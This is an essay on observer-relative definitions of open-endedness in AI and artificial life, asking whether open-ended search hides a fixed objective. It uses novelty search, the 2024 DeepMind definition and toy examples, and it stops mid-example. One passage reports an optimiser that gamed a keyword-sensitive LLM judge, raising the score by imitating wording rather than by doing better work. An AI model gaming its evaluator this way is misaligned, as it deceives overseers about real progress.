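# Observer-relative definitions of open-endedness and whether they admit a hidden target

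## Open-ended search and the charge that it hides an objective

Open-endedness is the capacity of a system to keep producing new and interesting outputs indefinitely. Researchers call each output an artifact, whether it is an organism, a picture, a game-playing program or a scientific paper. Much of the work on open-endedness comes from artificial life, the field that tries to recreate lifelike processes in software, hardware or chemistry, and the standard example there is biological evolution. In *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report on a workshop in York, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016) loosely defined an open-ended evolutionary system as one that can keep producing novel organisms instead of settling into a state that yields nothing fundamentally new. They added that the field had little agreement on precise definitions or measures.

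Most search programs start with a goal, score candidate solutions by how close they come to it, and stop when they reach it or get stuck. Evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection by breeding from the best-scoring candidates, usually work this way too. In *Open-endedness*, an article for general readers, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) observed that most evolutionary algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days before they converge or stall. Evolution on Earth, by contrast, has run for several billion years and has produced photosynthesis, flight and human brains. Technology seems to develop in a similar way, since nobody is working towards a final machine and one invention makes the next possible, much as the evolution of trees made giraffes possible.

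A program with this property could supply building designs, music or game worlds indefinitely. AI researchers have a further reason to want it. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that training on ever larger stores of existing text and images is unlikely to yield endless discovery by itself, and that a superhuman system will eventually have to create, refute and refine its own knowledge. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes self-improvement as a cycle in which a system learns from the data and problems it has, then generates new ones. Methods for learning exist, but nobody yet knows how to make a system generate data and problems that lead to continued progress. The Japanese company Sakana AI, which opened a laboratory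 for self-improving AI in 2026, took evolution as its model because evolution keeps building on its own past discoveries.

Definitions of open-endedness often deny that the process has a fixed objective or endpoint. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) collects several definitions from artificial life, including Tim Taylor's from 1999, in which new forms keep evolving and the system does not stop at some optimum. *Hyperagents* (2026) gives the current version, in which an open-ended system extends its own frontier "without a fixed objective or predefined end". Critics reject the claim that such a system has no fixed objective.

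### The case against objectives

The argument behind that phrase comes from the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. An objective function rewards a search for getting closer to its goal, but Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the stepping stones to a hard goal often do not resemble it. Humans descend from flatworms, but a breeder who scored flatworms for their likeness to humans would have discarded them. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures from one another's pictures, people produced images of cars, faces and butterflies, mostly from near ancestors that looked like something else. Visitors who set out to breed a particular thing often failed. Woolley and Stanley later made Picbreeder images the goals of an automated search that used the same algorithm and encoding, and it could not effectively breed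 them again. Lehman and Stanley argued from such cases that a search for a hard fixed goal stalls because the distance to the goal misleads it, while a search for an easy one stops innovating once it gets there. They concluded that a single fixed goal cannot explain a process that keeps innovating, and that evolution, mathematics, art and technology do without one.

Their alternative, novelty search, drops the goal and rewards each candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. The program records a candidate's behaviour as a point x, finds the k nearest points among the current population and an archive of past novelties, and averages the distances:

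ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. Candidates in thinly visited regions score high and get to reproduce. In one experiment the candidates were controllers for a simulated robot in a maze, and a robot's behaviour was simply the place where it stopped. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the goal point in 39 of 40 attempts. A search that rewarded closeness to the goal managed 3 of 40, because the maze had dead ends near the goal that trapped it. With two-legged robots, novelty search evolved walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for the search that rewarded distance. Novelty search has limits of its own. It beat the goal-directed search and a random one across 360 randomly generated mazes, but none of the three methods could reliably solve more than a few of the mazes with the longest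 routes.

### The critique

An obvious objection is that novelty search still maximises something. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) describes it as effectively a standard evolutionary algorithm with a novelty metric in place of the fitness function. Hertzmann (2022), in *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*, found it hard to write down open-ended search as an algorithm distinct from optimisation. He argued that novelty search, when applied to path planning, is essentially a variant of a classic goal-directed route-finding method. He also disputed the human examples. Stanley and Lehman had presented Elvis Presley's sound, which came out of unplanned playing around in the studio, as a discovery made without an objective. Hertzmann replied that the band did have one, "to record a good song", though it was much vaguer than the objectives engineers write down.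 In 2024, Soros and colleagues still listed the difference between open-endedness and optimisation among the questions for future work.

The general critique is that open-ended search still pursues a fixed objective, which its designers have moved into the novelty measure, the judge or the domain.

Each of these points has some merit. Somebody has to choose the novelty measure, and Lehman and Stanley write that it must suit the domain and capture the kinds of behaviour one hopes to tell apart. In the maze they measured where the robot stopped, which also determines whether it solved the maze, so the measure seems somewhat tailored to the task. But they also tried a description with 400 dimensions, built from nearly every point on the robot's route, and novelty search still solved mazes consistently. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley also responded to the worry that a search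 for novelty would wander forever. They argued that a two-legged robot can move in only so many ways, so the task constrains the search without an objective function. A critic can reply that the domain then partly replaces the objective, and that the experimenters chose the domain.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives a plain example of an objective moved into a judge. An optimiser made successive changes to an AI system, and a language model that was sensitive to certain keywords scored the results. Nothing in the record of earlier changes pointed the optimiser towards this weakness, but imitating the right wording was an easier way to raise the score than being more precise, and the score went from 23.1% to 80.0%. Judged by the score alone, this looked exactly like a real improvement. The builders had wanted better work on the task but got a system fitted to the judge. This loop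 had a task, and nobody presented it as open-ended. But suppose its builders had deleted the task, kept the judge and told it to reward whatever was interesting. The optimiser would have gone on producing what the judge scored highly, and a critic would fairly ask in what sense the objective had gone away.

Lehman and Stanley answered this charge early. They said that an objective in evolutionary computation describes an area of the search space towards which someone wants the search to go, whereas novelty favours no area, because it depends on where the search has already been and so changes constantly. The formula supports this, since a point that scores high early on scores low once its neighbourhood fills up. But the formula also contains dist, the rule for how different two behaviours are, which stays the same throughout the run. Both sides therefore describe the algorithm correctly,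 since Lehman and Stanley are referring to the changing scores and their critics to the fixed rule.

### New to whom?

Whether an artifact is new and interesting also depends on who is looking. Stanley and colleagues gave the example of bicycle gears, which count as an innovation only in a world that has hills and people who care to climb them. Artificial-life researchers had argued for years about how much of open-endedness is subjective in this way. Two later definitions address this by including an observer. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) describes the core of open-endedness as a process that produces, from time to time and over an infinite horizon, elements that an observer considers novel. A year later, Hughes and colleagues required that the observer find the artifacts both novel and learnable. This means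 roughly that surprises always lie ahead and that studying past artifacts always makes later ones less surprising. Their observer consists of a predictive model that learns and a loss function. The loss function scores how wrong each prediction was, and so determines which features of an artifact count as interesting.

The critics could hardly have asked for more. Here is a party with a scoring rule, written into the definition itself. In a footnote Hughes and colleagues even require the observer to fix the loss function in advance, without any knowledge of the system. They have a good reason. An observer free to adjust the rule could ignore what the system produced, make up a sequence of its own that it found novel and learnable, and credit the system with the result. With that in hand, the critique becomes a short argument:

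1. An observer judges whether a system is open-ended.
2. Judging needs a standard fixed in advance.
3. A fixed standard is an objective.
4. So every open-ended system has a fixed objective.

The first step is true under both definitions. The footnote supports the second, but only for the scoring rule, because the observer's predictions are supposed to change as it learns. If the third step also holds, the people who define open-endedness through an observer and also describe it as search without a fixed objective contradict themselves.

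### A critic, a producer and three senses of "target"

Suppose a critic has reviewed films by the same taste for thirty years. She wants a film to show her something new and to make sense by the end. Her taste is a standard, a rule for judging outputs whether or not the judgments affect them. If no film-maker reads her column, her taste doesn't affect the films.

Now suppose a producer commissions only the scripts he expects the critic to praise. Her taste has not changed, but it has become a selection rule, meaning a standard that determines what a system produces or keeps. Her reviews now explain why particular films get made.

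Neither arrangement has an end state, meaning a result that ends the search once someone reaches it. No film can permanently satisfy her wish to see something new, because by next year she will have seen it. The producer would have to add an end state separately, for example by promising to close the studio on the day she awards five stars.

All three are targets of a kind, and real systems mix them. In the maze experiment, the experimenters checked each robot against an end state, the goal point, to know when to end the search. This check did not affect which robots reproduced. Robots were selected by how far their stopping places were from earlier ones. The search therefore had a goal, but a different criterion steered it, and the word "objective" alone doesn't make clear which of the two a speaker means.

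One standard can also serve both to judge results and to guide the search for them. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) treats open-endedness as novelty in the right representation of the outputs, and says that the choice of representation "embodies the observer". Its representation comes from a model trained on images and text, which stands in for human perception. That model could be used only to rate finished simulations, but the paper uses it to search for simulations whose images stay as unlike their own earlier images as possible. The model's measure of similarity therefore determines which simulation the search selects.

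A selection rule can also differ from the quantity that a search maximises. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an AI agent proposed methods for reducing faults in other models, such as flattery of the user, and tried to raise a benchmark score. In one variant, a second model rated each proposal for surprise, and only proposals above 60 on its scale went on to training. The benchmark stayed the same. The winning methods were far more novel than those found without the filter, and they scored better on flattery and equally well on power seeking. The agent never tried to raise the surprise rating, but the rating still affected which methods it ended up with, so a check for hidden objectives that looked only at the benchmark score would have missed its influence.

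Step 3 of the argument conflates these senses of "objective". If the word means a standard, the step is true but trivial, and the conclusion only repeats what the definitions already state, that the observer judges by a rule. If it means an end state, the step is false, since the film critic has a fixed standard that no film can exhaust. Lehman and Stanley deny that novelty is an objective in a sense close to this one. If it means a selection rule, the step is true of some systems and false of others, depending on whether the observer's judgements affect the process that produces what is judged. A palaeontologist, for example, may find the fossil record endlessly surprising by a fixed standard, but those judgements had no effect on the evolution of the fossilised organisms.

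That last example does not show that evolution has no target of any kind. Organisms that fail to reproduce leave no descendants, whatever any observer thinks of them, and this works as a selection rule even though nobody wrote it. Lehman and Stanley reply that reproduction has little to do with what is interesting in evolution, since large, complicated animals reproduce more slowly and less efficiently than single cells. They may be right, but this is a different defence from saying that evolution has no target, and it needs a biological argument. The band in Hertzmann's Elvis example also had a standard, a good song, and presumably used it to choose which takes to keep. A good song was also an end state for a single recording, because at some point they had it and could stop, but it was not an end state for a whole career.

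The four-step argument cannot settle the matter for every system at once, but it can be settled for a single system by asking three questions: what is fixed, who fixed it, and does it decide what the system produces? The answer to the second is less obvious than it seems. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) counts a curious agent as open-ended only if the agent itself settles what is worth understanding. Many existing agents do not go that far. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), some define interest relative to themselves and their own history, while others use a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, as a stand-in for human taste, and neither group compares the result with what people actually select. Soros and colleagues noted that researchers evaluate most creative programs against the goals of an outside observer, and often inject those goals into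 the program. In such a program, the observer's standard is also a selection rule, put there by the observer or someone acting for the observer.

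## How the 2024 definition makes open-endedness depend on an observer

The observer in the definition that Hughes and colleagues gave in 2024 might only judge a system by a standard that has no effect on it, or it might bring an objective back in. Which of these is right depends on which parts of the definition the observer supplies and which it leaves to the system.

### The parts and the two conditions

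A system produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. An observer looks at them in order and keeps a predictive model, which after t artifacts gives a prediction X̂ₜ of any later artifact. A loss function compares this prediction with the artifact that arrives at some later time T. Hughes and colleagues write the loss as ℓ(t, T), and a higher loss means a worse prediction. For example, ℓ(10, 50) is the error in predicting the fiftieth artifact from the first ten.

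The system displays novelty if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

The E stands for an average over any randomness in the system, which an experimenter could estimate by running identical copies of it. If the observer stops learning at any moment, then for any future artifact, some still later artifact will be harder to predict. Artifacts may get easier to predict for a while, as long as a new record for prediction error always follows. The increases may also shrink, so errors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on would satisfy the condition. Hughes and colleagues relate this to what the economist G. Shackle called potential surprise in 1949, which is how much an outcome would surprise you if, when it came, you still saw the world as you do today.

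The system is learnable if

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here the artifact stays the same while the observer sees more of the sequence before it, and seeing more must always make the artifact easier to predict. This is strict, because a single uninformative artifact anywhere in the sequence breaks it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a weaker version, in which the extra history only has to be likely to improve the prediction.

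A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if it meets both conditions. The paper's example is a research lab whose papers are the artifacts, with a student at another lab as the observer. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and present-day particle physics harder still. But the papers she reads help her predict later ones. She pays attention to a new method and ignores the font. The definition represents this preference with a loss function that counts errors about methods but not errors about fonts.

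### A mouse, a student and an alien

In the paper's main illustration, a system designs aircraft for three different observers. A mouse may find every design novel but can't grasp the principles behind them, so the system isn't learnable for the mouse. The designs surprise an aerospace engineering student and she learns from them, so the system is open-ended for her. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands the designs but finds nothing new in them.

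The three observers in the illustration differ in what they know and how well they can learn, but they need not differ in taste. The alien could care about the same features of an aircraft as the student and still find the designs dull. Much of the observer-dependence in this definition is therefore unrelated to anyone's goals, and a critic looking for an objective in it should examine the loss function.

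Two observers with the same knowledge and ability can still disagree about whether a system is open-ended if they care about predicting different things. Suppose two such students watch a workshop that keeps inventing new wings but paints every aircraft white. The student who scores her predictions of the wings may find the workshop open-ended, while the one who scores only her predictions of the paint has nothing left to learn after a few aircraft. Hughes and colleagues accept this consequence. Their definition has no separate term for interestingness, which enters through "the observer's choice of loss function".

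### Two noisy televisions

White noise is a standard problem for theories of novelty, because it is never predictable and nobody finds it interesting. Hughes and colleagues consider a television that shows random noise from one unchanging distribution. A viewer can learn how often each kind of frame appears, and her predictions improve as she does. Once she knows these frequencies, the only remaining uncertainty is chance, and no later frame is harder to predict than any other, so the television is learnable but fails the novelty condition.

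A small calculation shows why the average matters. Suppose the television has only four pictures, all equally likely, and the loss is the viewer's surprise in bits, which is −log₂ of the probability she gave to the picture that appeared. A beginner who believes the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 loses (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits per frame on average. A viewer who has learned the true odds loses 2 bits, so watching helps. But if the beginner stops learning now, her expected loss is 2.25 bits for both the next frame and a frame a year from now. By the formula, novelty therefore fails from the first frame, whereas Hughes and colleagues describe it as failing once the viewer's model has converged. A viewer who knows the odds exactly can't improve, so for her the strict form of learnability fails too.

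If someone with a remote control keeps switching the television to arbitrary new distributions, each new channel can surprise the viewer. But the old channels contain no information about the next one, so a longer history doesn't generally help her predict it, and learnability fails. Watching more of the current channel helps her predict the rest of that channel, but learnability requires a longer history to help her predict every later artifact.

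It is less clear whether the second television passes the novelty condition. Hughes and colleagues write only that the viewer may experience novelty. If a fixed random procedure picks the channels and the expected loss also averages over that procedure, two distant channels have the same expected loss. The television passes only if every channel is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict, which arbitrary switching permits but doesn't guarantee.

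The 2024 paper applies the reasoning about the first television to foundation models that learn from a fixed dataset. An observer who could model the dataset would eventually find nothing new in the output, although retraining the model on new data or adding new material to the prompt could change that.

None of these verdicts depends on which pictures the viewer would like to see. An ordinary objective function takes an artifact and returns a score, so one can ask which artifact is best. The loss here takes both a prediction and an artifact, so the same picture scores high for a viewer who didn't expect it and low for one who did. It works much like the distance rule in novelty search, which stays fixed while the scores change with what has come before. Unlike in novelty search, though, novelty in the 2024 definition depends on what the observer has learned and need not correspond to any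 distance between artifacts.

### The same idea as compression

Hughes and colleagues also give a version in terms of compression, which they conjecture is equivalent under suitable conditions. The observer has a code, adapted to the artifacts seen so far, that turns each new artifact into a string of bits. Novelty means that, under the observer's current code, there is always a later artifact that needs a longer string. Learnability means that a longer history always gives a code that encodes a given later artifact in a shorter string. This version removes the observer's taste only if the code must preserve every detail, including fonts. Hughes and colleagues let the code discard some detail, so they again need a loss function to measure the reconstruction error. They suggest comparing the whole trade-off between code length and error to avoid depending on a particular error threshold, but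 somebody must still choose how to measure the error.

### Time horizons

Because no real observer watches forever, Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended, with time horizon τ, if it meets the conditions for all times before τ, and infinitely open-ended if it does so for every τ. Strictly speaking, no sequence can meet the finite version, because the last artifact before the horizon has no later one to outdo it. The idea is clear enough if one ignores the condition near the horizon. Problems like this may be partly why *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026), which cites their definition, describes the field as still lacking a rigorous one.

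Hughes and colleagues use the example of AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained it on a pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. In some tasks the agent has to find out which objects combine into something useful, under rules it may not be able to see. An automatic curriculum kept choosing tasks at the edge of what the agent could do. Hughes and colleagues treat the successive saved versions of the agent as the artifacts, and their observer is a human who tries to predict what the agent will be able to do. They report that novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because of limits on the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network, so they call AdA finitely open-ended with a horizon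 of about one month.

The evidence for that month is indirect because the Adaptive Agents Team measured how well agents did on tasks, not how well people predicted the next version of an agent. The team reports that training took about five weeks, one for a smaller teacher model and four for AdA itself. AdA had still not converged at the end, though improvement had slowed in separate runs that compared models of different sizes. A flattening score makes it plausible that new versions were becoming less surprising, but an observer could still be surprised by how an agent solves tasks after its score has stopped rising.

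AdA also shows that the observer's standard can differ greatly from a system's own targets. Each task had a goal, a condition that the world either met or didn't. The curriculum followed a fixed rule that favoured tasks with a high estimate of the agent's regret, meaning how far the agent fell short of what it could have achieved. The team chose this rule, and agents trained with the curriculum did far better than agents trained on random tasks. The human observer's loss function was neither this rule nor any of the task goals. If the observer were instead someone who cares about how gracefully the agent moves, the verdict on AdA's open-endedness might change, but every saved version of the agent would be the same.

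A horizon can also come from the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading Wikipedia articles in order of increasing difficulty. The articles keep surprising her, and the earlier ones help with the later ones, until her memory is full and she starts to forget. Once she has forgotten what a derivative is, an article on the chain rule becomes harder again, so learnability fails. If she reads only about elliptic-curve cryptography, she may understand every article before her memory fills up, and then novelty fails. In both cases the reading stops being open-ended because she runs out of memory or articles, not because she reaches a goal. AdA's levelling off was similar. Every real system may well stop eventually, but stopping doesn't imply that it had a goal.

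### What changes and what stays fixed

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the 2024 definition and write out a part that the original leaves implicit. They separate the observer's current state of knowledge from the procedure that produces it. After t artifacts the observer is in state

Mₜ = Obs(A₁, …, Aₜ),

where A₁ to Aₜ are the artifacts so far and Obs is the observer's way of learning. The state Mₜ changes with time. The procedure Obs, the loss function and the space of possible artifacts stay the same throughout.

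| Part | Does it change as artifacts arrive? | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | Yes | The artifacts, through the observer's way of learning |
| Way of learning | No | The observer's abilities, including memory |
| Loss function | No | The observer, before knowing the system |
| What counts as an artifact | No | Whoever applies the definition |
| Which observer to use | No | Whoever applies the definition |

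The choice of artifact is easy to overlook, but like the loss function, it helps determine which differences between two versions of an agent count. The single-agent version of AdA had a neural network with 353 million parameters, and someone could treat each artifact as the list of their values. Hughes and colleagues instead have the observer predict the agent's capabilities, which is surely the sensible choice.

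Even the observer's changing model follows from the history by a fixed procedure, so a critic could argue that the observer as a whole is one unchanging rule that maps histories to judgments. This is correct, but it doesn't follow that the rule favours any particular artifact. What will surprise the observer later depends on what the system produces now, which the rule doesn't determine.

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* uses a formula with no model that learns from the simulation. The image model that stands in for the observer stays fixed, and only the record of earlier images grows.

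### What supports the critique

The remark that interestingness is the observer's choice of loss function is good evidence for the critics. In Stanley and Lehman's account, a sense of what is interesting guides the search in place of an objective. Hughes and colleagues based their definition on this account and gave that sense a fixed mathematical form. Their definition therefore doesn't support the view that interestingness is too fluid to write down as a function.

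The loss function still doesn't fully determine what is interesting. Elsewhere in the paper, Hughes and colleagues equate interestingness with learnability. The two statements are consistent if the loss determines which features count, and the artifacts determine whether those features contain a learnable pattern. For example, an observer can choose to care about the exact order of the dots on a noisy screen, but that won't make the order predictable.

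Hughes and colleagues also call the choice of observer "a free parameter of great importance". They leave it open because they want the definition to cover biological evolution, which doesn't centre on humans, and systems that exceed human abilities. They also want to be able to ask whether a system could be open-ended for any observer at all. A critic may take the free parameter as an admission that the definition has no content until someone chooses an observer. Hughes and colleagues argue that once someone has chosen one, whether a system is open-ended becomes an objective question, because one can prove theorems about it or test how well people predict the system. They also raise the possibility that all reasonable observers would eventually agree.

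The free choice of observer is also a problem for the critics. If an objective drives a system, changing the objective should change what the system does. But under the 2024 definition, anyone can apply a different observer, with a different loss function, to the same run without changing its outputs. The observer's loss function is therefore a poor candidate for the hidden cause of those outputs.

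The remaining rule is that the observer must fix the loss function before knowing anything about the system. This prevents the observer from fitting the loss to the system, but a designer could still learn the loss and fit the system to it. So the rule ensures a fixed standard but doesn't settle whether anyone builds that standard into the system.

### Whether the observer stays outside

However, Hughes and colleagues state that the observer cannot intervene on the system. If that holds, the observer is like a palaeontologist studying fossils, and its loss function can't steer the search.

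The statement that the observer is outside the system is weaker than it looks, because it comes in a comparison with an older list of conditions for open-ended evolution and neither formula expresses it. The formulas contain only artifacts, predictions and losses, so a sequence that the observer influenced could satisfy them too. Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to observe itself. When an observer's judgements feed back into the system, they call the observer a proxy observer, because it is no longer outside.

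*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) had already used the same sort of measure as a drive. In its theory, data are interesting to an observer for as long as the observer is learning to compress them better. A dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring because neither allows further progress. This is close to the 2024 definition, but Schmidhuber's observer is also an agent. It receives a reward for every bit it saves and chooses its actions to earn more, which makes its standard a selection rule.

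*ROTATE* (2025) makes the observer in the 2024 definition part of the system. The method trains an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, for example in a kitchen game where players pass onions across a counter. It generates a partner with whom the current agent does much worse than a well-matched agent would, trains the agent with that partner and all the earlier ones, and repeats. *ROTATE* argues in an appendix that the method is open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' sense. The agent is the observer, the partners are the artifacts, and the loss is the agent's regret, the gap between its results and the well-matched agent's. Since the method picks each new partner to maximise this regret, *ROTATE* concludes that novelty holds "by construction".

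Here the observer's standard determines what the system produces. Choosing regret as the loss also seems to break the rule that the loss must be fixed without knowledge of the system, because the designers built the system around regret.

The argument for novelty has another problem. If the method finds the partner that causes today's agent the greatest possible regret, no later partner can cause that same agent more. But the novelty condition holds the observer's knowledge fixed and requires a later partner to cause more regret. The condition can therefore hold only if the method falls short of the maximum. It may well fall short, because its search is imperfect and it also requires the partners to be competent.

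Under the 2024 definition, an observer's losses rise as it predicts further ahead and fall as it learns. Simply maximising the loss doesn't produce this pattern, because a system that always produced whatever the observer would currently predict worst would produce its hardest artifact first. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether anyone can optimise for open-endedness directly.

### What the definition concedes

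The definition openly includes a standard, the observer's loss function, and neither of its conditions has any meaning without that function. Whoever applies the definition chooses the observer, so it is fair to ask them why they chose that one. For AI research, Hughes and colleagues choose humans because they want artifacts that are valuable to people. In machine learning, a loss function is usually an objective, since training consists in reducing it. If the observer learns this way, the definition does involve a fixed objective, but it is the objective of the observer's model. The system is open-ended only if that model never finishes reducing its loss.

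A system that reached its goal and then stopped or repeated itself would fail the novelty condition. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a program whose objective is to pass a Turing test, which need not produce anything new once it has passed. But the definition does not exclude a system that aims at an end state without reaching it. People tried for centuries to square the circle, which is impossible. A program with an impossible goal could in principle produce novel and learnable attempts forever, and so meet the definition while having a fixed objective.

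The definition leaves open what selection rule, if any, an open-ended system follows. Sheth and colleagues say that the definition introduces subjectivity, and also that open-ended systems do not optimise a fixed, explicit objective. These claims are compatible because the subjectivity can belong to the observer alone. But Sheth and colleagues add that designers may encode their values wrongly in the process, so that the system systematically favours bad outcomes. A process that systematically favours some outcomes has a selection rule, even if no one wrote it down as an objective.

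A system can meet the definition whether or not the observer's loss guides it. Hughes and colleagues count AdA as open-ended, at least for a month, and *ROTATE* describes its own system as open-ended too. In *ROTATE*, the observer's loss determines which partners the system generates. In AdA, the human observer's loss has no effect, and the system selects using a rule that the engineers chose for other reasons.

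## Counting, a random walk and noise as tests of the definitions

AdA and *ROTATE* are too complicated to check exactly against the two conditions of the 2024 definition. For much simpler systems, we can calculate whether the conditions hold and see how much the verdict depends on the observer.

The 2023 definition by Sigaud and colleagues is weaker than the 2024 one. It requires only that the process will always, at some later point, produce something the observer finds new. The observer can be a person or an algorithm that measures novelty, and it need not predict or learn anything. Sigaud and colleagues prove that such a process must generate infinitely many distinct things, since another new one is always still to come. A process that cycles forever through a finite set therefore does not meet the definition.

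### Counting and ever higher speeds

Sigaud and colleagues give two trivial cases that meet the definition. In one, an agent's goals are to count from 1 to N, for larger and larger N. In the other, a robot has to travel at higher and higher speeds that approach its top speed without reaching it. Both are open-ended for what they call naive observers, though neither is what researchers mean by open-ended learning.

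They propose two remedies, which can work together. One is a more demanding observer, who accepts only things that are "substantially new" or "interestingly new". This easily rules out the robot. Suppose its top speed is 10 metres per second and its targets are 9, 9.9, 9.99 and so on. An observer who ignores differences smaller than 0.01 finds nothing new after 9.99. But counting still qualifies as open-ended under any fixed tolerance, because the numbers grow without limit. An observer who notices only differences of a thousand or more still finds something new at every thousandth number. To reject counting, the observer needs a reason to find the next thousand numbers as dull as the last, and the phrase "interestingly new" doesn't give one.

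The other remedy is to require new spaces of goals as well as new goals. An agent might go from counting to stacking blocks to drawing. However, a generator could also produce the multiples of 2, then of 3, then of 4, and each set could qualify as a new space. Sigaud and colleagues concede that the new spaces can be trivial too and that the definition would need further conditions. Their suggested practical test is to plot the number of distinct goals an agent has discovered and check whether the curve levels off. This doesn't rule out trivial cases either, because the curve for counting is a rising straight line.

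The same problem arises when researchers replace the observer with a measure of complexity. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) call a system open-ended if, after any state, it eventually reaches a more complex one. One standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. They show that under this and similar measures, a computable system is open-ended exactly when it produces infinitely many different states. A program that lists all strings of 0s and 1s in order is therefore open-ended under this definition.

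Hernández-Orozco and colleagues respond with a stronger definition, in which complexity must not fall much once it has risen. The list of strings fails this because it occasionally reaches a long row of zeros, which a very short program can output. Their paper also uses measures that give random strings a low score. This definition has no observer, but somebody still decided that random strings and large falls in complexity should not count.

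The 2024 definition does better on counting if the observer spots the pattern. She then predicts every later number exactly, so her error is always zero and counting fails the novelty condition. But suppose another observer always expects the last number to repeat. With squared error as the loss, his loss for the Tth number after seeing t of them is (T − t)². This rises as he looks further ahead and falls as he sees more, so counting is open-ended for him forever. This isn't very damaging to the definition, since an observer who never notices that the numbers go up by one is hardly a learner, but a strange verdict from a sensible observer would be more worrying.

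### A walk decided by a coin

Suppose a system starts at 0 and tosses a fair coin at every step, adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. Each artifact is the position after a toss. An observer who has seen t positions predicts that every later position will equal the current one. This minimizes her expected squared error, because heads and tails cancel on average. Each further toss adds 1 to the variance, so her expected squared error for position T is T − t.

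Another observer has the same knowledge, but her loss scores only whether she correctly predicts the position to be odd or even. Every toss changes the position by one, so it is even after an even number of tosses and odd after an odd number, and she is never wrong.

| Positions seen (t) | Position predicted (T) | Expected squared error | Error on odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
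| 10 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 15 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

Under squared error, novelty holds because a position further ahead is always harder to predict. Learnability also holds because each new position an observer sees shortens the distance to a given later one, as the comparison of t = 10 with t = 15 shows. Both conditions always hold, so the walk is infinitely open-ended. Under the odd-or-even loss, the error neither rises nor falls, so both conditions fail. The coin, the run and the observers' knowledge are the same in both cases, so the different results are due to the loss alone.

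The random walk is driven entirely by chance, like the two noisy televisions. It passes the test that the switched television fails because each position is the sum of all the tosses so far, so an earlier position always helps predict a later one.

Critics who suspect that whether a system counts as open-ended under this definition depends mainly on the loss function can cite the table. But the loss doesn't affect where the walk goes. No position ends the walk, and nothing selects some positions over others, so the only target is the observer's standard. If the walk counts as open-ended, an open-ended system doesn't need a hidden objective to drive it. This result helps defenders of open-endedness, though presumably none of them wants a coin as an example.

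### What the observer of the walk learns

The observer's predictions improve although she learns nothing about how the walk works. She knew at the start that the coin was fair, and watching only gives her a more recent position. Someone who saw only the fifteenth position would predict the twentieth just as well.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, draw this distinction with simulated chains of magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. In one chain of a billion spins, each spin influences only its neighbours, always with the same strength. An observer needs only the last spin to predict the next, and they write that there is "nothing to 'learn'" from a longer stretch. In another chain, this strength changes every 400,000 spins, and an observer can estimate its current value more accurately as she sees more spins. Bialek and colleagues measure how much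 information the past gives about the future. As the observed stretch gets longer, this information levels off for the first chain but keeps growing logarithmically for the second.

A small change to the walk creates something to learn. Suppose each step also includes a constant drift of unknown size, which the observer estimates from the average step so far. Her expected squared error becomes

(T − t) + (T − t)²/t,

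where the second term is the cost of not knowing the drift exactly. When she predicts ten steps ahead, this cost is 10 after ten positions but only 0.1 after a thousand. She really is learning a law here, yet the drifting walk gets the same verdict as the fair one. The learnability condition looks only at the total error and can't tell knowledge of a law from news of the latest position.

One could fix this by requiring that the earlier history help even an observer who already has the latest artifact. That excludes the fair walk but keeps the drifting one, because an observer who doesn't know how many steps were taken can estimate the drift better from the history than from the latest position alone. But the fix would also exclude some systems one would want to keep, such as a textbook that a scholar rewrites every year, preserving everything worth preserving. A reader of the latest edition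 gains little from the earlier ones, however inventive the next edition is.

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* objects that novelty and learnability don't show that an agent is getting better at anything. The walk is also an extreme example of this problem, which Sigaud and colleagues describe as the main limitation of their own definition.

### Noise and a bad forecaster

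Hughes and colleagues say their definition has an advantage over the 2023 definition because it can rule out white noise. Whether it does so depends on the observer's model as well as the loss.

Suppose a system produces independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A sensible observer predicts 0 every time, has an expected squared error of 1 at every distance, and finds that both conditions fail. Another observer is convinced that the numbers are about to climb. At time t he predicts 1 for the next number, 2 for the one after that, and in general T − t for number T. His expected squared error is the variance plus the square of his mistake:

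1 + (T − t)².

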